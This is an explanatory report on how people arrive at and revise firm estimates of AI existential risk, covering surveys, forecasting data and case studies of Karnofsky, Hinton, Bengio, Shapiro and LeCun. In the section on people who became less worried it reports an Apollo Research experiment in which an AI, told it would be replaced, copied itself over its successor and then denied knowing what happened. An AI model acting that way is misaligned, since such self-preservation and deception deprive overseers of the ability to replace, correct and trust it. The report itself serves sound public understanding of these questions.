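# How people come to hold firm views on AI existential risk

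## What do people disagree about, and what makes a view firm?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future or of its control over that future. A world where people survive but machines make every important decision, with no way back, would also count as an existential catastrophe. Estimates of this risk vary widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a study in which one group put the chance at 0.1% and another at 25%.

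A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Here, "concerned" people are those who think the chance is substantial, and "skeptics" are those who think it is very small or that the case for it is weak. Much of their disagreement is about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers or users intend.

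### The case for concern and the grounds for doubt

The case for concern starts with companies trying to build AI systems that outdo people at most intellectual work, including designing better AI. If they succeed, each generation of systems could help produce the next, an idea that *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good. Developers train such a system on huge amounts of text rather than writing its goals line by line, and nobody understands the resulting numbers well enough to check what goals it has learned. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known concerned writers, say that researchers grow AI rather than build it, as Sigal Samuel reports in her Vox essay, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of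 how fast to develop AI, the danger rises with capability, because a stronger system has a higher chance of acting on goals nobody meant to give it, and people are more likely to lose control of it. If nobody could reverse that loss of control, there would be no second attempt. Competition also makes it harder to be cautious. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

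Doubters reject different steps of the argument for existential risk. Some think AI is a normal technology, on the scale of electricity or the internet, and that society will adapt to it with research and sensible rules, as it has before. Others accept that the systems are impressive but deny that runaway improvement is near. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that AI's recent mathematical results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. A disaster could also fall far short of ending humanity. Some of the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) expect smaller catastrophes to come first and push governments into protective measures. All of these objections share a complaint that every estimate relies on analogy and argument, because nobody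 has watched a civilization build a superintelligence.

### Who believes what

Yudkowsky and Soares, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, are at the far pessimistic end. Yudkowsky has put the odds of doom at 99.5%, and Soares told Samuel that his figure is "above 95 percent". Soares objected to the word "risk", since nobody in a car heading for a cliff would speak of gravity risk. But their prediction is conditional on someone building superintelligence, as the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, indicates, and they want all efforts to build it to stop. Yudkowsky still believes that alignment is possible in principle, but he thinks nobody is close to knowing how to achieve it.

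A larger group of concerned people gives figures of roughly 10% to 50%, and many of them work at the companies building AI systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. People this concerned usually also have high hopes for AI. *Pacing the Frontier* opens by saying AI could help create a dramatically better future, before turning to the "real risk" that it outruns human understanding and control.

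The next group thinks the risk is real but small, at a few percent or well under one. Lohn cites a median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 among superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term predictions. People who give low figures may still care about the risk. In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, a 2025 forum discussion, one participant in the effective altruism movement (which tries to do the most good with given resources, and funds much AI safety work) called the extinction case "much overstated" but still leaned towards moderate regulation.

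Optimists expect advanced AI to go well, so they see delay as a loss. Some of them, the accelerationists, want AI built faster. Another participant in the same discussion thought the risks of existing AI were no greater than those of smartphones. This participant expected greater risks from future systems, and proposed to handle them with liability law and by giving AIs economic rights, such as the right to own property, but worried that regulation would hold back AI's potential.

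Some critics do not fit on this scale because they object to the conversation itself. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, excerpted by Semafor, called existential-risk narratives fearmongering and "not constructive", and asked for attention to biased decisions, lost jobs and the misuse of facial recognition. The technology critic Paris Marx goes further. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that Marx treats apocalypse scenarios as a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products and makes everyday harms look minor. Marx's claims are about the effects of extinction talk and the motives for it, so someone could accept them all and still hold a p(doom) of 5%. An argument about alignment will probably not move such a critic much, because the objection does not depend on how likely extinction is.

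### How views are spread

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports the newest survey of AI researchers. More than half of respondents favor slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. This shows how far unease has spread beyond safety campaigners, but not how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 2% may want to slow down because the stakes are so high, while someone who puts it at 30% may oppose a slowdown because less careful developers would take the lead.

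The most recent source of probability estimates is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They did this for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's estimates were as follows.

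| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert's estimate of the risk from AI this century changes fivefold depending on how fast AI progresses. So two people can agree about how dangerous powerful AI would be and still report very different risks, because one doubts it is coming soon. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15% by 2100, with AI the largest part of that risk.

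These figures are not p(doom) estimates, however, because they count disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. The deaths of some 800 million people would be unprecedented, but most of the species would survive. The figures also exclude a permanent takeover by machines in which no one died.

Experts and superforecasters disagree less about lesser harms than about extinction. Many people who dismiss the risk of extinction still expect AI to do serious damage. The median expert saw a 62% chance that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, and the public's figure was 35%.

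The most quoted number comes from an older survey, conducted in 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in top AI venues. One question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, the kind of gap that arises when a minority gives very high figures. The question received 1,321 answers, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study that put the same question to 241 language models. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question.

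Critics doubted that such answers deserve much weight. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that most respondents were probably not "performing a careful risk analysis". A researcher who had ignored the invitation guessed that junior people, and people keen to share their views, were more likely to reply. Both points make the 5% weaker evidence of the actual danger. It is better evidence of what researchers say when asked, though less so if that guess about who replies is right. It also reflects views from 2023, several generations of AI systems ago.

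### Why the figures are hard to compare

Besides Hubinger's figure, Klainerman collects two others from people in the industry. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. The three figures are hard to compare as measures of alarm. Williams might give a far lower number for the world he expects, if he expects governments to act, and nobody can convert Irving's 50% into a figure for one decade.

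The period alone can produce most of a disagreement. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats catastrophe as a hazard, a chance per month that it happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is 0.01 a month, it adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), about 11%. Keep the same hazard for ten years and the sum is 1.2, which gives 1 − e^(−1.2), about 70%. Two people who agree about the danger in every single month could therefore announce 11% and 70%. (Few people expect a constant hazard. The arithmetic only shows how much the time limit matters.)

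Time limits also change when people repeat estimates. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) attacks p(doom) as a statistic with no data behind it, and restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as a chance that AI destroys us by 2030, which is less than half the time he allowed.

Definitions vary just as much. Shendruk takes doom to mean extinction, while the AI Impacts question also includes permanent disempowerment. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Wennerberg quotes, gave "maybe 20%" to a still broader outcome in which, within a year, problems with misaligned AI stop people from going about life normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war. Shlegeris's 20% and Hubinger's 10% are answers to different questions, so the two men don't necessarily disagree. Asking for percentages rather than odds can also change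 people's answers.

Lohn thinks there is a deeper problem than sloppy definitions, which is that a single probability hides how much of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance. Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6, if the unseen faces are all blank, to 4/6, if they all have stars. An estimate of 1/3, based on the faces you have seen, hides that range. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, the strength of the evidence for a claim, and the 4/6 Plausibility, what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. He argues that nearly all the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is of this kind, and very little is randomness like that of the roll.

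He proposes three numbers that sum to one: certainty that catastrophe will come, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert whose p(doom) is 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which is a settled judgment that catastrophe is fairly unlikely. Another might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The ratio of for to against is the same, so the probability is again 25%, but the second expert admits to knowing almost nothing, and a policymaker should want to know about that difference.

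People usually defend p(doom) by saying that words are worse. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader could take "meaningful" to be 2% and another 40%, without either noticing that they disagree. This defense seems right, and it is a reason not to drop the numbers altogether. But it is hardly an objection to Lohn, who is asking for more numbers. The harder question for his scheme is whether experts who struggle to give one honest figure could give three.

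### Credence, confidence and firmness

People who call someone's view strong may mean that the probability is extreme, that the person feels sure of it, or that nothing will change the person's mind. In this report, a firm view is a probability estimate, high or low, that its holder expects to change little in response to new arguments or evidence.

People can feel sure of a view without holding it for long. Samuel compares reading the two sides to looking at the rabbit-duck drawing, because each story seemed complete until she flipped to the other. A person can also keep the same view for years while admitting uncertainty, for example by saying that nobody really knows, settling on an estimate of 5%, and regarding every further argument as speculation.

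People can also hold extreme credences without holding them firmly. A skeptic who puts the risk at 1% might jump to 30% on seeing an AI system copy itself out of a laboratory and resist removal. A concerned person at 90% might drop to 20% if someone demonstrated a reliable method of alignment. Neither view is very firm, because something that could happen next year would change it.

The arithmetic of updating, which means changing a credence in response to evidence or argument, makes this more exact. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A credence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 90% is 9 to 1. A person who expects the next argument for doom to have a ratio of about 1.05 therefore expects their credence to barely move, from 1% to 1.05% or from 90% to 90.4%. People will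 expect a ratio that close to 1 if they think that clever people would have produced a clever argument for doom whether or not doom was coming. A skeptic at 1% and a concerned person at 90% can both think the same of arguments on either side, and then their views are equally firm.

Because of the same arithmetic, measuring persuasion in percentage points can be misleading. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves the skeptic from 1% to 2.9%, the concerned person from 90% to 96.4%, and someone at 50% to 75%. The person who started at 50% will look far more open-minded than the other two, even though all three responded to the evidence in the same way.

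## What do people who changed their minds say changed them?

Most people with firm views on AI risk never explain how they came to hold them. A few have changed their minds in public and written about why, and some of those also left a record of their earlier views. Most of the famous ones became more worried.

### Waiting for the experts to object

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later helped run Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. He first heard the case for AI risk in 2007, from people who explained the ideas of the Singularity Institute (the old name of the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work). In May 2012 he published a long critique, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. He called the institute's claims about the importance of its work wrong and poorly argued, and thought the work might make a catastrophe more likely.

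Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute seemed to assume powerful AI would be an agent rather than a tool. A tool works out an answer and leaves a person to act on it, as a mapping program does with a route, while an agent acts on its own to pursue a goal. Nobody Karnofsky asked could give him a good reason for the assumption.

Four years later he explained his reversal in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and at greater length in a companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas, so he looked at who endorsed them and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. He inferred that computer scientists had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. His doubt hadn't started with the tool argument, which was his best guess at those counterarguments.

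In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked on machine learning. He came away with the impression that their colleagues had no particular rebuttal and were either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. Then in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out and thought it made much the same case as the institute, only more clearly, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. But it won a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that the problem was real. The criticisms Karnofsky saw struck him as weak, and none of the AI researchers who criticized the book used his tool argument. After a conference in early 2015, he concluded that there was no hidden rebuttal.

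He had misread the experts' silence as evidence against the argument. Silence counts against an argument only if experts are more likely to stay silent when they have a rebuttal than when they have never thought about the matter. Once he believed that most of them had never thought about it, their silence was hardly evidence.

Very little of this is about AI. He did learn some things about the technology, mainly that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, might make agents easier to build than tools. But he ranked that below what he had learned about the experts. According to the LessWrong Wiki's page on him, two members of the institute's staff had answered his critique directly on LessWrong, the rationalist community's website, but he doesn't list either reply among the things that changed his mind.

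Karnofsky's memory of his old views mostly agrees with what he wrote at the time. In a June 2010 post on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010), he already saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and thought it a shame that so many people laughed the subject off, although he did not recommend giving to the institute. He therefore changed his mind less than the 2012 critique suggests. He had accepted for years that the danger was possible, but he gave up the belief that somebody must have refuted it. His 2016 account barely mentions one of his old doubts. In a 2011 conversation that GiveWell published, the technology investor Jaan Tallinn admitted that nobody could say how much safety tools were worth so long before anyone needed them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

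By 2016 he was calling AI risk an outstanding opportunity for donors. He had also begun to give less weight to a lack of expert endorsement when judging strange ideas. This probably made his new view firmer than the old one, which had rested on a guess about experts that a few years of conversation could overturn. He now works on safety policy at Anthropic, according to his biography at Clearer Thinking, a podcast. He took the job years after he changed his mind, so it cannot have caused the change, though it might make it harder for him to change back.

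### Surprise at what the machines could do

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for the neural network research behind today's AI. Both began voicing alarm about AI publicly in the first half of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release.

Hinton had believed for decades that machine intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, a method he helped to develop, which works out how to adjust each connection to reduce the network's errors. He assumed this could not beat a brain that had evolved over millions of years. "A few months ago, I suddenly changed my mind," he told an audience at Cambridge in spring 2023, as the New Statesman reports. He told Lazarus (2023), for *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months. One thing that had shocked him was that PaLM, a Google language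 model, could explain why a joke was funny. He left Google that May to speak about the danger, according to Fortune (2023), but at a conference covered by MIT Sloan he also gave his age, 75, as a reason.

The argument Hinton gives most often is about copying. A digital network can run as many identical copies, and the copies can share what they learn directly. People have to explain things to each other in words, and Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* gives the rate of speech as about 39 bits a second. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that ChatGPT changed things for the general population, but that for him the change came when he saw this advantage of digital minds. Noema instead attributes his "epiphany" to GPT-4.

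The joke, the new model and the argument about copying could all have played a part, but which mattered most affects what would reassure him. A few years of disappointing chatbots might do so if a chatbot's performance convinced him, but they should make little difference if the argument about copying did. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he said, "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," and described himself as just sounding the alarm.

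Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind even faster. In The Economist in June 2022, he called the language model GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" because it gave confident answers to nonsensical questions. About a year later, he said in a podcast interview that the pace of progress had caught him off guard and that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought machines that rivaled human intelligence were too far off to worry about. He wasn't sure AI would destroy humanity, and much of his dread was that people would become insignificant next to something they could not understand.

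Bengio has described his own change in the most detail. Before 2023 he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", so he believed society would enjoy the benefits of AI long before the dangers arrived, and it seemed difficult to design safety measures for future machines that would probably be quite unlike the current ones. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but content to carry on with his own research. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language and its appearance of reasoning, and GPT-4 did better still, apparently without any new principle. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

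In 80,000 Hours' interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), Bengio told the host, Rob Wiblin, that he had encountered the arguments about losing control of AI more than a decade earlier, and that one of his students, David Krueger, had pressed them on him. In 2019 he read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about that danger. The arguments hadn't moved him because he could accept them and still think the danger wouldn't arise until a later century.

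Doubt that human-level AI will arrive soon can keep a person's estimate of the risk low. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a researcher sees a 10% chance of human-level AI within twenty years and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it comes. The researcher would then put the risk over those twenty years at 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If ChatGPT raises the first number to 90%, the estimate becomes 18%, although the researcher has learned nothing new about whether such a machine would turn on people. Before that change, an argument about alignment that doubled the second number would have raised the estimate only from 2% to 4%.

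### Children, careers and self-image

Bengio doesn't think evidence was enough to change his mind. In the 2023 essay he wrote that it is painful to accept that your life's work may be destructive, and that people naturally look for reassuring arguments. His 20-month-old grandchild was constantly in his thoughts. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he said that he had not taken the arguments seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, and that love, not fear, had made him change course.

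He told Wiblin, more bluntly than he had told others, that he had looked away from the risk because he was working to make AI smarter and "you want to feel good about your work". He said money had nothing to do with it. Most people can't overcome a feeling like that by reason alone, he said, and need another feeling to counter it.

Wiblin was not comfortable with this kind of explanation. People who disagree with him say that those worried about AI have read too much science fiction or need to believe that their safety work matters, and he finds these claims neither credible nor persuasive when they are said of him. Bengio agreed that the arguments had to be answered one at a time. He wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* in 2023 that he would really like to be convinced there was no need to worry. He talked to people who thought things would be fine, but they did not convince him.

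Bengio answers thirteen reasons for not worrying in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay from July 2024. To people who say that AI only predicts the next word, he replies that the danger depends on what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Others compare the worry to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite stake justifies acting on even a minute probability. Bengio points to the survey in which the median AI researcher put the probability at 5%, which is not minute. He tells those who want to speed up AI development that it would be better to cure cancer a little later than to risk losing everything.

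In all these replies, Bengio puts the burden of proof on those who say there is nothing to worry about. Because the stakes are so high, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that. An argument that cut someone's credence from 20% to 5% would be a major success in most debates, but it would not change Bengio's conclusion, since he told Wiblin that he could not sit by if there was even a 1% chance of everyone dying. He also said he was completely at ease with the possibility that he is wrong. So he can hold a very firm view of what to do without a firm credence. A skeptic who thinks the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to hold back a useful technology could read all thirteen replies and still disagree.

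### People who became less worried

David Shapiro, a YouTuber, gives the fullest account of leaving the safety movement in his 2025 post *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*. He joined a couple of years before ChatGPT and wrote a book that assumed superintelligence was coming very soon and would be impossible to control. He proposed giving AI values that would make it more benevolent over time.

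Then he ran his own alignment experiments and found it not difficult to give an AI any values he wanted. He asked other people in the movement for data or models to back up their fears and decided that they had none. He also argued that geopolitics made a pause in AI development impossible, and says that people ganged up on him for it. He noted that campaigners had called for a pause in 2023, that it didn't happen, and that nothing bad followed.

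The experiments are relevant to the risk, at least for the models of the time. The bullying may have had as much to do with his leaving, but it isn't evidence about the risk. Some of his other evidence is poor. He suggests asking Claude or ChatGPT whether it cares about human life, and counts its yes as a point in AI's favor. But companies train chatbots to give agreeable answers, so a chatbot would probably say yes whether or not a far more powerful version of it could be trusted, which makes the answer very weak evidence.

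Shapiro also dismissed the experiments in which AI systems had misbehaved. Researchers had set up the situations artificially, so he thought the results revealed little about how AI behaves in the world. That same spring Bengio was presenting such experiments as pretty strong clues. In one, by the testing group Apollo Research, an AI system read in its files that a new version would replace it. It planned to copy itself over the new version, did so, and claimed not to know what had happened when asked. Bengio took this as an early sign of self-preservation that could become dangerous in a more capable system. Both men knew about the experiments, so more of the same kind would probably not have led them to agree.

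Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, are often cited on the optimistic side for their 2023 essay. *AI Is Easy to Control* argues that developers can inspect and adjust every number inside a neural network, while parents and governments shape human behavior without such access to brains. Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. The essay argues for their view but doesn't describe how they came to hold it, so it is much better evidence about the risk than about how people change their minds.

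Bengio has since regained some optimism. In January 2026, he said in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier, he had felt desperate and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. His outlook changed through his research on a design he calls Scientist AI at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025. Today's models first learn to predict what a person would write and then to produce answers that people reward. A Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, and would have no goals of its own. It could act as a guard on other systems by predicting whether a proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if so.

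By April he had come to see a way to prevent people from losing control of AI by accident, so he thought this was less likely than a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship. In September, amid a run of resignations at AI companies, he warned in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) that humanity was "losing control". These statements are consistent because he had become more hopeful that a solution exists, but not that companies would stop to use it.

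Bengio's theory of why people look away from bad news also applies to this change. He wants to feel good about his work, and he has now become confident in a solution he is working on. He admits that few others who focus on catastrophic risk share his confidence. When 80,000 Hours posted the interview on an effective altruism forum, one reader who called himself a big fan was still pretty skeptical of the strategy, and another expected that a Scientist AI would kill everyone anyway. None of that makes the mathematics wrong, but if Bengio's career is a reason to discount his earlier calm, it is also a reason to discount his current hope.

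### The colleague who stayed put

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not come to share their concern. He knew the technology as well as they did and saw ChatGPT arrive at the same time. Bengio, who calls him a friend, says they have debated the issue many times. In October 2024, LeCun told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S."

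The difference may lie in why each man was confident. Bengio had relied on the danger being far off, and ChatGPT made it look closer. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 Scientific American essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and does not follow from intelligence, so a machine could be extremely clever without having it. LeCun also thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however fluent they become. A fluent chatbot does not refute either claim. According to Goldman, LeCun holds that today's AI systems do not pose catastrophic risks, and plenty of concerned people would agree, because they fear later systems.

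Career stakes do not explain very well why LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun led AI research at Meta, Hinton worked at Google, and Bengio had spent more than thirty years on the research he came to fear. Hinton, though, was near retirement and had less to lose by speaking out.

### How far to trust the stories

People are often wrong about why they made a judgment. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence in a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it mattered when the researchers suggested it had. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who only heard an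 experiment described tended to guess the same causes that the participants gave. They concluded that participants were mostly offering a plausible theory of what would influence someone, rather than observing what had influenced them.

Karnofsky's account of changing his mind about AI deserves more trust than people's explanations of why they chose a pair of stockings, because he took years rather than a minute and wrote down his views along the way. Still, "I realized the experts had no rebuttal" is the kind of reason that a person who prizes careful thinking would find plausible. He mentions that he was also growing fonder of the effective altruism community over the same years, which made him more inclined to trust its arguments. Neither he nor anyone else can know how much of the change came from that.

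People's accounts of why they changed their minds also get neater as they retell them. In his 2023 essay, Bengio attributes his change mainly to his new estimate of when human-level AI will arrive, and gives his grandchild as a reason he can't put the matter out of his mind. In the 2025 talk, he says love made him act. He may have come to understand himself better, or he may have settled on the version that audiences remember.

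Other people also simplify these stories. TIME described Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral", but he remembers first looking for its mistakes. The BBC reported in a 2023 headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he denies telling anyone. Wiblin, trying to establish Bengio's earlier view, recalled him telling The New York Times in 2019 that fears of losing control were delusional. Bengio denied using the word, and Wiblin then thought it might have been "ridiculous", and perhaps only about the *Terminator* scenario. Bengio's change of mind was much smaller if he had mocked only that scenario than if he had dismissed the whole idea of losing control.

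These cases are not a random sample either. Newspapers wrote about Hinton because an inventor who turns against his invention is a good story. They had less to write about the many researchers who were surprised by ChatGPT but kept their views. Someone who quietly stops worrying about AI has little reason to publish an essay about it, or even to keep thinking about the subject. Shapiro did publish, but he already had a YouTube audience, and he admits that going viral for saying AI might kill everyone was "intoxicating". The shortage of documented moves toward skepticism is therefore only weak evidence that such moves are rare.

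## Do arguments and counterarguments move the people who hear them?

The people in the previous section changed their minds over months or years and explained it afterwards. Experimenters can measure changes of mind without relying on such explanations. When they ask people how likely an AI catastrophe is, show them an argument, and ask again a few minutes later, most people give the same answer both times.

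### Reading a single argument

AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, polled about 570 Americans in 2024 and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or leave people substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

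The first version of the poll listed counterarguments under each argument. For example, one argument on the AI Impacts wiki is that people will build highly competent AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare, and that these systems will end up controlling the future. The counterarguments listed under it are that AI may not have goals that are bad for humans, that competence is only one kind of power, and that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations.

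Of the 40 people who saw arguments with counterarguments attached, 21 lowered their estimates of AI existential risk, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. People often lowered their estimates even while saying they found the argument fairly compelling. The organizers removed the counterarguments for the main round of 500 people, and more people then raised their estimates (20%) than lowered them (15%), while 65% kept them the same. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points.

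The result is probably not due to chance, even though the sample was only 40 people. If each of the 28 people who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 80 tries. A bigger weakness is that the organizers changed the text between rounds instead of randomly assigning people to the two versions, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

It is not clear why a few lines of reply outweigh the argument above them. People who start with a fairly high estimate may already know the case for worry from films and the news, so only the replies are new to them. Or they may give most weight to whatever they read last. One reader of the results suggested adding an answer to each counterargument, which would help distinguish between these explanations. If people give most weight to what they read last, the answers should raise their estimates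 again.

The organizers introduced one of the eleven texts as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was a dummy whose only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates and third from the top for being compelling. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from noise, but the result may be due as much to the poll itself. With 500 people and eleven texts, each text had about 45 readers, of whom perhaps nine raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so the ranking could easily change if the poll were repeated. Some answers were also hard to make sense of, such as those of one person who rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

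For the same reason, the ranking of the arguments is only tentative. Texts about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as dangerous tools or the speed of change, raised estimates more than texts about AI as a rival species. The text on expert opinion did worst, which surprised the organizers because people so often cite experts when they defend their concern in public. But that text gave 5% as an example of the credence that experts put on human extinction, while participants had started at a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. As one commenter pointed out, participants who started above 5% may have moved towards the experts' number. That would be a sensible response, even if the figure was meant to alarm them.

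LessWrong readers also responded poorly to the appeal to expert opinion, but for a different reason. One commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* said that AI experts had a terrible record on this subject because they had mostly dismissed the prospect of human-level AI. Karnofsky's change of mind depended on what experts said and didn't say, and he may have been unusual in giving their views so much weight.

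### Sliders, buttons and odds

Participants in AI Impacts' poll answered with a text box, a slider or a row of buttons, and the format made a large difference to their answers. People with sliders changed their estimates more in both directions, presumably because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice. People with buttons gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. Their options included "under 1%" and "1-5%", and Nathan Young, one of the organizers, thinks seeing these made a low answer feel more acceptable.

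The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a public survey connected to its 2022 forecasting tournament. The median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds. Commenters on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about the cause. One thought that percentages lead people to pick numbers between 1 and 99, whereas odds remind them of lotteries. Another suspected that the odds version lowered estimates because it included examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among experts, most of whom had already thought about the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the commenter who had raised the issue replied that the effect could be weaker than in the public survey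 and still lower estimates a thousandfold.

People sound much more alarmed when asked to agree or disagree than when asked for a probability. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% of participants agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". Taken literally, "likely" means a probability above 50%, but the median in AI Impacts' poll, which surveyed different people, was 11%. In the 2024 survey, 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, so some participants must have agreed with both statements.

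Many members of the public evidently have no settled p(doom). They come up with an estimate when asked, and come up with a new one when asked again a few minutes later. A shift of a percentage point or two between the answers may therefore have little to do with the argument they heard in between.

### An evening at Harvard

People who attend a public lecture on the subject have probably given it more thought. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, who cowrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then raised objections in a conversation with him that lasted about 35 minutes. One was that language models may be better able to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

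*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The main question used one of the three wordings that Grace and colleagues had used with AI researchers, but asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, such as 20-40%.

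Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median answer went from the 40-60% range to the 60-80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the effect sound bigger than it was, because a median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle cross a boundary.

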